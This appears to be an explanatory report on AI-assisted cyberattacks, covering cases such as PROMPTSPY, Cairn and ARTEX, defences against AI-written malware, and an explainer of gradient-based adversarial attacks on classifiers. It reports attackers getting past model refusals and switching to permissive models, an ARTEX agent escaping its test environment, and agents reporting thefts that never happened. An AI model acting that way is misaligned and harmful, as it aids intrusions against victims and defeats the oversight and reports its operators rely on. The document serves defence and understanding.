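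PROMPTFLUX was an attempt at polymorphic malware. It prompted Gemini to rewrite its code, and one version requested a complete rewrite every hour. But the author had switched off the function that would install the new code, and Google saw no sign that the program could yet compromise a computer or network.

Hourly rewriting would also give the malware many chances to break. Suppose each rewrite has a 99% chance of working and a broken copy can't repair itself. The chance that the malware still works after *n* rewrites is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 79% after a day and 18% after a week. Each copy must also carry the access key and the request for the next rewrite. A scanner can still look for these unless the model disguises them too.

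HONESTCUE, malware that Google found in September 2025, prompts Gemini to write a small program that downloads and starts other malware. It then compiles the reply and runs it in memory, so this code is never saved to disk. Many ordinary programs download and open files, so the provider would have trouble recognising the request as malicious. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that one person or a small group was still testing the idea. One of the stored requests was only for a program that displays a greeting.

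Researchers at New York University built PromptLock as a ransomware prototype. It used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write scripts that could run on several operating systems. In August 2025, the consulting firm Ankura (2025) described it as advanced ransomware, but noted that it was probably a proof of concept. PromptLock shows that the design can work for ransomware, but it isn't evidence that criminals were using it.

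Attackers did use a different program, QUIETVAULT, on victims. It steals login tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services where programmers share code. It then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to search for more secrets, so the attacker doesn't have to supply an access key for a model.

### How PROMPTSPY operates a phone

PROMPTSPY, a backdoor for Android phones that the security company ESET first identified, makes much better use of a model's ability to adapt. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes how it works:

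1. The malware reads the screen through Android's accessibility features, which exist to help people with disabilities use their phones. This gives it a list of the visible buttons and text, with their positions.
2. It sends the list to Gemini along with a goal.
3. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and the coordinates for it.
4. The malware performs the action as if the user had touched the screen. It can then read the new screen and ask again.

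One known goal is to pin the malware in the phone's list of recent apps, which helps keep it running. A fixed script could do this on one phone but might tap the wrong place on another whose menus look different. Because the goal is separate from the rest of the request, Google thinks the developers meant to use the same loop for other tasks.

PROMPTSPY's developers also planned for some of the design's weaknesses. They can send the malware a new Gemini key without reinstalling it, so it can keep working if it loses one key.

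Some of PROMPTSPY's most troublesome functions don't need a model. It can record a PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later, and it puts an invisible cover over the "Uninstall" button so that tapping the button does nothing. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its app store.

### Moving the model to the attacker's side

An agent framework avoids several of these problems because the victim's computer never has to contact a model. The framework runs on the attacker's server, queries a model for the next step, and sends the resulting commands to the victim's network. Many of the frameworks that attackers use were published for penetration testing, in which a company pays experts to try to break into its systems.

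Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that Kaspersky, a security company, found this arrangement in attacks on educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The malware on the victims' machines contained no AI and ran the commands it received. People did the first part by hand, breaking in through a database server, looking around for about a day and then waiting two weeks.

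An agent framework called CyberStrikeAI then took over. It secured its access and examined the first machine within two minutes, then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it moved to other machines, collected passwords and exported a database in less than an hour.

This kind of attack became widely known in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, including scouting, exploiting flaws and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. Some of the passwords Claude reported obtaining didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

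### From a plan to stolen passwords in six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant investigated an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of credentials from others. According to Help Net Security, the attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for AI agents to plan, build and run the campaign in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning for weaknesses, fixed errors and switched between internet addresses "without manual intervention". The attacker still decided what to steal and supplied the instructions.

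According to CyberInsider (2026), Google's researchers considered the attack's speed and independence more important than its techniques, which were not new. The attack traffic also came from the first victim's legitimate addresses, which made it harder for other organisations to recognise.

### Turning a software update into an attack

By November, Google had found a system that needed even less help. When a software company fixes a flaw, anyone with both versions of the code can compare them, and the changed lines point to the flaw. Websites that haven't installed the update are still vulnerable. Attackers have long made these comparisons by hand.

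A framework called exploit_agent automatically compared the two versions of popular web applications, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) and ran it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) reports that this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws without a person involved.

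The claim covers only those stages. Someone had to set up the system and connect it to the models, and a comment in its settings described it as a pilot. Its task was also easier because the software's developers had already found the flaws, and their fixes showed where they were. The server that held data stolen from victims also held scripts for guessing passwords and taking control of websites, so exploit_agent may not have been responsible for all the thefts. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* notes that Google distinguished such activity from attacks that are autonomous at every stage.

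Models also often produce exploits that don't work. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, released fixes for two flaws. Hundreds of broken AI-written exploits then appeared online, and security experts had to check each one. The failure rate is unknown because nobody has published a count of how many others worked. The people who posted the broken exploits may not have tested them, whereas a system like exploit_agent runs its code and can learn from the result. An attacker with thousands of websites to try can also tolerate many failures.

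### Cairn, an agent that keeps trying

Cairn is an open-source framework that runs a model in a loop. The model reviews what it has confirmed so far, then chooses and runs one action, and the framework records the result as a new fact. The loop ends when the model decides it has reached the goal or run out of options, or when a person stops it.

In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn, an open-source AI penetration-testing framework, in 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained access or obtained data at 10 of them. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that the operator often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. At a US teachers' union, the framework logged access to more than a million member records.

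The operator sometimes gave more help than that. One task included the addresses of a company's remote-access servers and shared passwords for several sites, which someone must have collected beforehand. Unit 42, which investigated the attacks, found mostly familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and old flaws. It concluded that AI had increased the number of attacks but not their complexity. Even so, one person or a small team had attacked 19 organisations within two weeks.

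Amazon's security researchers found a case that required more ingenuity from the agents. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) describes attacks on universities in East Asia that began on September 8, 2026. The operator supplied a list of addresses and told the agents to get control of a machine. At one university, they spent about 16 hours on a database server and more than six hours trying over 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords, but both attempts failed.

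The agents then found a previously unknown flaw in a medical imaging program. They went from mapping the program to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes, and took full control of the server in a later session. The operator stepped in for one session to give them a route into a second university's network and direct them to other machines there.

On the day those attacks began, Google reported that it had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit unknown flaws entirely without human help. The university case comes close, because nobody told the agents where to look for the flaw. Their persistence may have mattered as much as their skill, since a person might well have moved on to an easier target after 22 hours of failed attempts, which is nearly three working days.

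Other attackers got much less from their agents. In July, Unit 42 described a hacker who sent an instruction over Telegram to an agent running on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The agent then chose which software to attack, found exposed servers and tried published exploits, all by itself. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that for one program, n8n, the agent found 25,209 servers in China, sampled about 100 and probed roughly 40. Three ran vulnerable versions, but none had the settings the exploit required.

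None of the hacker's autonomous attacks succeeded, while at least three manual ones did, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026). The agent also accidentally published the operation's files online, where Unit 42 found them. The later successes with Cairn involved different models and targets, so they don't measure how much agents improved over the summer.

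### ARTEX and the FBI alert

ARTEX has drawn the most official attention. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, saying it was for authorised testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), a person defines the targets, and a model breaks the job into objectives that the system can verify. "Planner" agents then choose the steps, "worker" agents carry them out, and a "reporter" agent writes up the findings.

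On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, such as an administrator's, in less than three hours. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026), the FBI also said that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations. That may be true, but many of the known users are experienced, including Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had broken into at least eight US telecommunications companies by late 2024.

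The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but others had already copied it. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet, according to NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026).

One of the FBI's main examples is an attack on customers of the software company ConnectWise by Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft considers aligned with the Chinese state. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) says that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer environments, but Microsoft says that the group attempted to sign in to that many. The security firm Huntress saw sign-in activity in almost 1,000, with more than 300 successes.

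It's also unclear how much of that success was due to AI. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that automated password guessing produced more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones. The attackers got in with credentials stolen from ConnectWise's apps, and nobody has established how they stole them. Huntress noticed that the attackers went through the customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested "a script working from a target list". An ordinary script may therefore have done the most productive part of the attack.

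The security company CrowdStrike could see more clearly how the operator and the agents divided the work, because it recovered transcripts of an ARTEX operation. Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and CrowdStrike confirmed activity after the break-in at nine of them. The agents planned and ran the commands, and when one route failed, they tried another. The operator gave instructions in Chinese at decision points.

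In one attack, on a Greek government body, the operator also gave the agent a 2022 file from the organisation's mail server. It contained authentication keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's login and read mailboxes, then found network settings in one user's sent mail and used those to get further in. It combined the pieces quickly, but it couldn't have started that way without the old file.

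By November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to many incidents involving agent frameworks, some of them at federal agencies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). In early December, US officials told The New York Times that hackers linked to China were suspected of using ARTEX against FBI and Agriculture Department systems. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* notes that the FBI's November alert made no such connection, and China denies involvement.

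### Faster but easier to notice

Google's analysts say that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". A careful human intruder might run a few commands and then wait to blend in with normal activity, whereas an agent tries many things quickly and leaves records of each.

@IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* (2026) gives examples from Google's investigation of ARTEX. In one campaign, the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account deep into the victim's systems, but their fastest time was 15 minutes. While checking what an account could do in Amazon's cloud, ARTEX triggered 27 logged events in 23 seconds. In another case, errors in the logs suggested several agents were overwriting each other's work. Some attempts failed because the account lacked permission or security software blocked them.

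Microsoft found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and doesn't hide its behaviour by default, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion about agent frameworks in general, but warned that future ones may be stealthier.

The noise an attack makes helps defenders only if they can respond in time. Microsoft saw an agent go from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a company's cloud store of passwords and keys in five minutes. Florian Roth, a security researcher at Nextron Systems, notes that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to shut down an important system may take an hour.

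### How much autonomy have investigators seen?

Agents have now run almost every stage of an intrusion without step-by-step human instructions, though in different cases. They have chosen software to attack, found flaws, broken in, moved between machines and copied data. In the best-documented successful attacks, a person usually chose the targets, and often broke in first or supplied stolen credentials. The DeepSeek agent chose its own targets after one instruction, but did not break into anything.

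Google forecasts sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. The university attacks already needed so little supervision that full autonomy seems close.

The evidence on autonomy is unusually detailed because several attackers left their servers open. Investigators could read the settings, instructions and session logs of exploit_agent, the DeepSeek agent and the Cairn operation against universities. These cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Microsoft warns that no single AI company can see all of ARTEX's activity, because ARTEX works with almost any model (Infobae, *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques*, 2026). An attacker who secures the server and runs a local model may leave evidence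 only on the victims' systems.

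## What stops AI-made malware?

An attacker can use a language model to rewrite a malicious program as often as they like. Rewriting defeats a list of known hashes, but it is less effective against a scanner that looks for well-chosen phrases in the code, and it barely changes what the program has to do on the victim's computer. Edward and Eslamimehr (2026) write in *CogniCrypt* that AI-generated malware makes signature-based defences obsolete, but the evidence so far doesn't support so strong a claim.

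Researchers have measured how much AI-written code varies and how well a few detectors catch it. The evidence on most other defences, including nearly everything AI providers do, comes from the companies that sell or run them.

### A new hash, but the same job

SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a file that contains only the word "hello" a hash that begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes a single byte, but the new hash begins 185f8db3, so a list that includes only the first hash won't match the changed file. Attackers don't need AI to change a file's hash, since any programmer can add a meaningless byte to each copy.

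A model can write the same malware in many ways, but every version has to carry out the same basic steps. Ransomware has to find the victim's documents, read them and replace them with encrypted copies. A password stealer has to open the file where the browser keeps its passwords and send the contents somewhere.

### How much does AI-written code vary?

In *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write the same data-stealing program 200 times. One part found files, one encrypted them, one sent them out, and a main script ran the other three. The model got a description of what the code should do and, for half of the programs, also got notes on earlier versions and an instruction to write something different. Automated tests sent errors back to the model, so all 200 programs worked in the end.

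To compare two programs, the researchers turned each one into a tree that shows how its instructions fit together. They then counted the fewest changes that would turn one tree into the other:

*distance = changes needed / number of elements in the larger tree*

Two programs with the same structure have a distance of 0. The average distances were:

| Part of the program | Description only | Told to vary |
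|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Encrypting them | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Sending them out | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Main script | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The model varied most of its code without being told to. When it was told to, it used a different encryption design in each of the 100 programs.

Signatures still caught the programs when the researchers searched for phrases of up to ten code words that recurred across them. In each half, one phrase from the main script was enough to catch all 100 programs. Even using only the most varied part of the programs, the researchers needed just three phrases.

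The experiment made this easier than it would be in practice. The recurring phrases came from the file names and connections between files that the researchers' instructions had fixed. Malware without such fixed connections might have no phrase in common. The researchers also chose the phrases after seeing all 100 programs, whereas an analyst may have only one or two. And they didn't check how often the phrases appear in legitimate software, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

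Tools that group malware by structure did much worse. Among the deliberately varied programs, a standard method left about nine in ten of the file-finding, encryption and main-script parts outside any group. By contrast, for three of the four parts, a machine-learning model that compares what code means put every version in one group. Hortea and colleagues consider this a problem for defenders because the model can't tell the variants apart. But a defender who wants to recognise a malware family might find this useful, as long as legitimate programs don't land in the same group, which the study didn't test.

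A working program cost about $0.41, or $0.73 with the instruction to vary the output, so an attacker could afford a new one for every victim.

Small models that run on an ordinary computer did poorly. The researchers tried seven on the file-finding part, and the best one, with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote working code in 5.1% of attempts. They conclude that open-weight models aren't yet stable enough for this, but that conclusion is too broad to draw from such tiny models. Pianese and colleagues trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on real malware and got much better results, though on a different task.

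### Testing detectors on AI-written samples

Edward and Eslamimehr tested their own detector and four existing ones on 2,500 AI-written malware samples. Theirs was 97.5% accurate. The existing detectors, two based on signatures and two on machine learning, were roughly 45% to 89% accurate, or 8.4 to 52.2 percentage points lower.

One analysis system is meant for malware that hides its behaviour until some condition holds, such as a particular date. An analyst who runs this malware on the wrong day sees nothing suspicious. The system runs the program, records the condition at each fork in the code, and works out an input that would send the program down the other branch. Most programs have too many branches to try them all, so a language model ranks them by how likely they are to lead to malicious behaviour.

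The 97.5% accuracy figure warrants caution because the same researchers built the system and the collection of AI-written samples, and because accuracy doesn't separate missed malware from false alarms. They also advertise "provable guarantees", but their proofs assume that the system's classifier is correct, which is what a test should establish.

The poor scores of some existing detectors are more believable and are compatible with Hortea's result. A signature can work well once an analyst has seen part of a malware family and picked a good phrase, but the signatures already in a product may be little use against a family nobody has analysed.

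### Watching what the program does

Behavioural detection doesn't depend on how the code is written, but it may act late. If a rule stops any program once it has overwritten 50 documents in a minute, the victim still loses those 50.

Pianese and colleagues provide the best evidence that rewriting doesn't escape such rules. Their AI-written programs typically triggered nearly the same rules as real malware, even when the code looked quite different. Their test shows what a product could notice, but it doesn't show whether the product would stop it.

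Reports from real networks are encouraging but come from vendors. They include Unit 42's alerts for FunkSec and the cases in @IT where security software kept ARTEX from spreading.

Anthropic reports that GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware. If one did, the agents changed and rebuilt the program, and they were designed to repeat this until no product detected it. Attackers used to need time and skilled work to get around a new detection, and Anthropic argues that AI now shifts that burden back to defenders.

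This is the most worrying case for anyone who relies on detection, but Anthropic's warning applies specifically to static detections, which check a file's code. The warning includes no figures for how many rebuilds the agents needed or how long the new versions went undetected.

An attacker can test malware against a security product anyone can buy, but testing it against a company's private rules, such as an alert when an accounts computer copies the whole customer database, is much harder. Some of the group's programs also froze security updates on infected machines, so a computer that suddenly stops updating is worth checking.

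### Searching for the model's traces

Scanners can look for malware that calls an AI model by searching files for its requests and access keys. Keys are easy to spot because many follow a fixed format, such as Amazon's long-term cloud keys, which start with AKIA. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis by Cisco's Talos security researchers of AI logs and files that attackers left behind, describes a thief who searched victims' data for that prefix. Defenders can run the same search on suspicious files.

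A key alone is weak evidence that a program is malicious, because ordinary programmers often leave keys in their code. The security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new keys, passwords and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). A stored request to find and copy someone's documents is much stronger evidence.

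Defenders can also watch for traffic to model providers. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the Android malware PROMPTSPY sends its requests to the same internet address as any other program that uses Gemini. Such traffic is no sign of malware on the laptop of someone who uses a chatbot all day, but it is a strong warning on a payroll server that has no reason to use AI. The company could block it there.

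A key found in one copy of PROMPTSPY may no longer be in use, and an agent framework on the attacker's own server leaves none of these traces. These searches make sense given how the malware works, but Google gives no figures for how often they catch it.

### Closing the routes an agent uses

Agent frameworks mostly get in through known flaws and stolen credentials, so faster patching closes many of their ways in. But keeping up is getting harder. Google found that disclosures of flaws and exploits for them nearly doubled between January and August 2026, according to Help Net Security. Patching also can't stop exploits for flaws that have no fix yet, which reached 22 in August, up from an average of 8 a month in 2025.

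It doesn't help with stolen credentials either. About 64% of the working secrets that GitGuardian found in 2022 still worked four years later. Many organisations apparently never cancel exposed keys, though doing so takes far less effort than most security projects.

On October 30, 2026, Mandiant and Google's threat analysts published *ARTEX and Friends*, which gives guidance on agent frameworks. According to @IT, Mandiant recommends limiting access to the systems that administrators use to control everything else, issuing short-lived credentials with few permissions, and dividing networks into zones. It also recommends alerts for unusual logins, API requests and data volumes.

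A less familiar recommendation is to cap the number of messages a business application can send. In one ARTEX case, the attackers used a company's own notification feature to send a test email to more than 1,300 employees. A malware scanner had nothing to detect because the feature was working as designed.

Most of these measures work without anyone deciding anything, which is important when an agent can finish an attack in minutes. For example, an attacker can't use an expired key, however fast the agent is.

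Alerts are less dependable. These frameworks generate a lot of suspicious activity, but defenders have to be monitoring for it. In November 2026, the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's ARTEX agent had escaped its test environment and broken into an internal sales tool. The tool accepted a predictable credential and didn't limit bulk copying, and the company's monitoring didn't flag the activity.

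Decoys exploit AI agents' tendency to try almost everything they find. A defender sets up fake servers and credentials that no employee would use, so any contact with them is suspicious. Microsoft says decoys reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems. According to @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖*, defenders can also plant false evidence of success to make an agent stop early.

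Check Point's look inside ten exposed ARTEX systems suggests why that could work. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) describes a campaign in which agents exchanged more than 400,000 messages while trying to steal cryptocurrency. Some agents reported successful thefts even though the attacker's wallet was empty, because a service had returned the word "success".

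The rest of this advice is based mostly on common sense and experience from investigations. Help Net Security reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency gives much the same advice and warns that no single measure is enough. But nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar organisations with and without these measures, so it's hard to say how much each one helps.

### Refusals, classifiers and vetted users

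Model providers can act earlier, before any malware exists. The simplest defence is a model that refuses to write it.

In the logs that Talos collected, refusals gave little protection. Most attackers got what they wanted without sophisticated tricks. One attacker, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs, was building a tool to flood websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had written the basic tool. Hortea and colleagues also got past the safeguards of Claude Opus 4.6 using already widely known techniques.

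These logs probably make refusals look less effective than they are, because an attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves little for Talos to find. Google's records do include failed attempts.

Even when a model successfully refuses a request, the attacker may just switch to another model. In Check Point's ten ARTEX systems, safeguards intervened only when the operator used Claude Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. One of the attackers in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task without refusing.

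Providers also use classifiers to spot misuse. Like spam filters, these can miss abuse or block legitimate use, because a request to find a flaw in a program could come from an attacker or from the program's developer. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it uses what it learns from attacks to improve Gemini's classifiers, but it doesn't publish how much misuse they catch or how many honest users they block.

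A provider can block more requests without shutting out people who have a good reason to make them if those people can get access separately. In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's September report offers some support for this approach. The hackers the company caught had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and it found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. But this is Anthropic's own finding, and it can't include misuse the company missed. The report also covers only December 2025 to August 2026, before the 5.2 versions came out.

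Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, sees little point in such restrictions. He reads a joint warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as a sign that they no longer think anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities away from attackers. That may be true in the long run, but even a few months' delay would help, because defenders could use the restricted model to find and fix flaws before open-weight models catch up.

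### Banned accounts and resold access

When a provider recognises attackers, it can ban their accounts, which can also shut down criminal services that depend on those accounts. According to Google, one such service, Xanthorox, runs on commercial models whose safeguards have been bypassed, although its sellers present it as an independent model.

Banning an account is less effective against an attacker who has many. UNC5673, a group linked to China, used software that pools accounts from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Another China-linked group tried a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. ARTEX can switch automatically to another key or provider when a key reaches its usage limit, and a ban on a key would probably slow it down no more than a usage limit does. Google suggests that providers look for the network traces of these pooling services, which could expose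 many accounts at once.

Attackers also steal access to AI services from paying customers. Google found a server managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services, according to Help Net Security. The criminal group UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other gangs, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

Cancelling a stolen key works immediately, but someone has to notice the theft first. In one case, a botnet made millions of requests in about 24 hours before its stolen credentials stopped working. In another, described by Anthropic, an extortionist used a stolen key for about three weeks and attacked other organisations with it. Some victims of such thefts faced more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million. A spending limit would cap the loss and cut off the attacker.

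Google calls the cost of premium models one of the main barriers for attackers. Underground shops lower that cost by reselling access to models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the short pieces of text by which providers measure use.

Attackers who are content with a cheaper model already face a low barrier. Check Point studied an ARTEX campaign that stole certificates for signing iPhone apps and used about 36 billion tokens. At the official prices of DeepSeek, whose models dominated in the exposed systems, those tokens would cost an estimated $700 to $1,500. That is 2 to 4 cents per million tokens, less than the cheapest resold access. At the top resale price, they would cost $900,000. Stopping resale would therefore mainly hurt attackers who want the strongest models.

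### Models that no provider can switch off

Providers cannot stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model by banning an account or revoking an API key. The attacker can also remove the model's safeguards, and ARTEX works with models altered in this way.

Running a capable model takes expensive hardware, but attackers can hijack someone else's. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) describes hackers who ran AI on their victims' cloud systems. Google links the activity to UNC6508, a suspected Chinese espionage group that targets academic, medical and military research. SiliconANGLE describes the group's role as suspected, and notes that running AI this way hid the hackers' requests from commercial providers.

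The victim is then in a better position than any AI company to notice. Running a language model keeps powerful processors busy, and in a rented cloud that usually shows up in the usage records and on the bill. But a research institute that already runs its own models might easily overlook one more.

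## How does an adversarial input make a model err?

A classifier turns its input into numbers and combines them into a score. An attacker who can work out which way each number pushes the score can change them all slightly, so that every change pushes the same way. No single change matters much, but together they can carry the score across the threshold. (Planted instructions work differently, because a language model follows them much as it would follow its user.)

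### The attacker's problem

Let *x* be the input, written as a list of numbers, or features. The features of a photograph are the colour values of its pixels, and those of an email might be counts of particular words. If *f(x)* is the classifier's answer, the attacker wants a change *d* for which:

*f(x + d) ≠ f(x), and no feature changes by more than e*

The limit *e* is meant to keep the input's real meaning the same, so that a changed answer is an error. Without it, anyone could change a classifier's answer by swapping a photo of a stop sign for a photo of a yield sign, but the new answer would be correct.

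Most digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Under a limit of 16/255, the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 16, or about 6% of the full range. The limit is only a rough guide to what people notice, since a faint pattern is easier to see against a clear sky than on a gravel path.

Some attackers need a model to give one particular wrong answer. If a malware detector has only two classes, any error on a malicious file is the one the attacker wants. But a model that describes pictures can be wrong in many ways, so making it name an object the attacker chose is much harder than making it err.

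### Why many small changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

*s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b*

Here *s* is the score, *n* is the number of features, each *w* is a weight and *b* is a constant. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker raises every feature that has a positive weight by *e* and lowers every feature that has a negative weight by *e*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that every feature then pushes the score upwards. If *m* is the average size of a weight, ignoring plus and minus signs, the total is:

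*change in score = e × m × n*

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 features with an average weight of 0.02, and the attacker can change each feature by 0.1. Changing one feature moves the score by only 0.002 on average, but changing all 1,000 moves it by 2.

Many classifiers turn the score into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)). A score of −1 gives a 27% probability of phishing and a score of +1 gives 73%, so raising the score by 2 can change the result from "probably not phishing" to "probably phishing". A phisher would reverse every change to go from 73% to 27%.

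Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because they mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.02 in size and the attacker raises or lowers each feature by 0.1 at random, the score typically moves by about 0.1 × 0.02 × √1,000, or 0.06. An increase of that size raises the probability from 27% to 28%. With 100 times as many features, the chosen changes would have 100 times the effect, but random ones only 10 times. A classifier can therefore be accurate on grainy photographs and still misclassify a carefully altered one.

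Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. It got 1.6% of the original images wrong and 99% of the altered ones. Each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be a large change in a photograph. But these digits are almost pure black and white, so people can still read them easily.

### Following the slope of a neural network

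In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the other pixels, so a feature has no single fixed weight. But anyone who has the network can calculate, for a particular image, how fast the output would change with a tiny change to each pixel. The list of these rates is the gradient. An attacker uses it to decide how to adjust the image, much as developers use a similar gradient during training to decide how to adjust the network.

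The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, makes the change in a single step:

*d = e × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))*

- *x* is the original input and *y* is its correct answer.
- *θ* stands for the network's parameters, the numbers it learned in training.
- *J* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is.
- *∇ₓ J* is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each feature of *x*.
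- *sign* replaces each slope with +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative (a slope of zero stays zero).
- *e* is the size limit, so each feature with a slope moves as far as the limit allows.

For a linear classifier, this gives exactly the attack in the previous example. For a neural network it is an approximation, but it often works. On handwritten digits, with the same limit of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images. Its average confidence in the wrong answers was 97.6%, so high confidence does not show that an answer is correct. With photographs, the changes can be much smaller. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled a panda as a gibbon after each pixel was changed by about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

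In 2013, before the fast gradient sign method, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to get past classifiers, including one for malicious PDF files. The same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes invisible to the human eye could fool neural networks, and that an image altered to fool one network often fooled others too. Their search for these changes was slow, whereas the fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient calculation.

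Its weakness is that the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide further away. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, study a stronger version, projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and recalculates the slope before each one:

*xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)))*

Here *xₜ* is the altered input after *t* steps, *α* is the size of each step and *L* is the loss, the same quantity as *J* above. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any feature that has passed the limit back to it. For example, suppose the limit is 0.1, each step is 0.03 and the slope stays positive. After three steps, a feature has risen by 0.09. The fourth step would make the rise 0.12, so the projection reduces it to 0.10.

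Mądry and colleagues also checked whether this search misses inputs with a much higher loss. For each of five images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points within the limit, and the final losses were similar. Rare exceptions could still exist, but an attacker who relies on gradients seems unlikely to find them.

### Are neural networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear classifiers. The success of their one-step method supports this, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against it. Many common networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces that meet at bends. If the explanation were right, an original image and its altered version should lie on the same piece. The paper reports that they lie on different pieces, and that there are more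 bends in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

This rules out the explanation in its strict form. But the one-step method only needs a slope that points roughly the right way, and a path with many bends can still go steadily uphill. The linear example is therefore still a good guide to how small changes add up, though it doesn't fully explain why deep networks are so easy to fool. The bends also help explain why repeated steps work better than one. Mądry and colleagues found that larger adversarial changes matched the original slope less closely.

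Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (2025) attacked five image classifiers in *Testing the limits*, and the simpler networks sometimes resisted the attacks better than the more complex ones.

### Attacking a model from outside

These calculations require the model's parameters, so attacks that use them are called white-box attacks. Someone who wants to get past an email provider's filter usually doesn't have its parameters. Zarras and colleagues describe three ways to attack without them, which differ in what the attacker can see.

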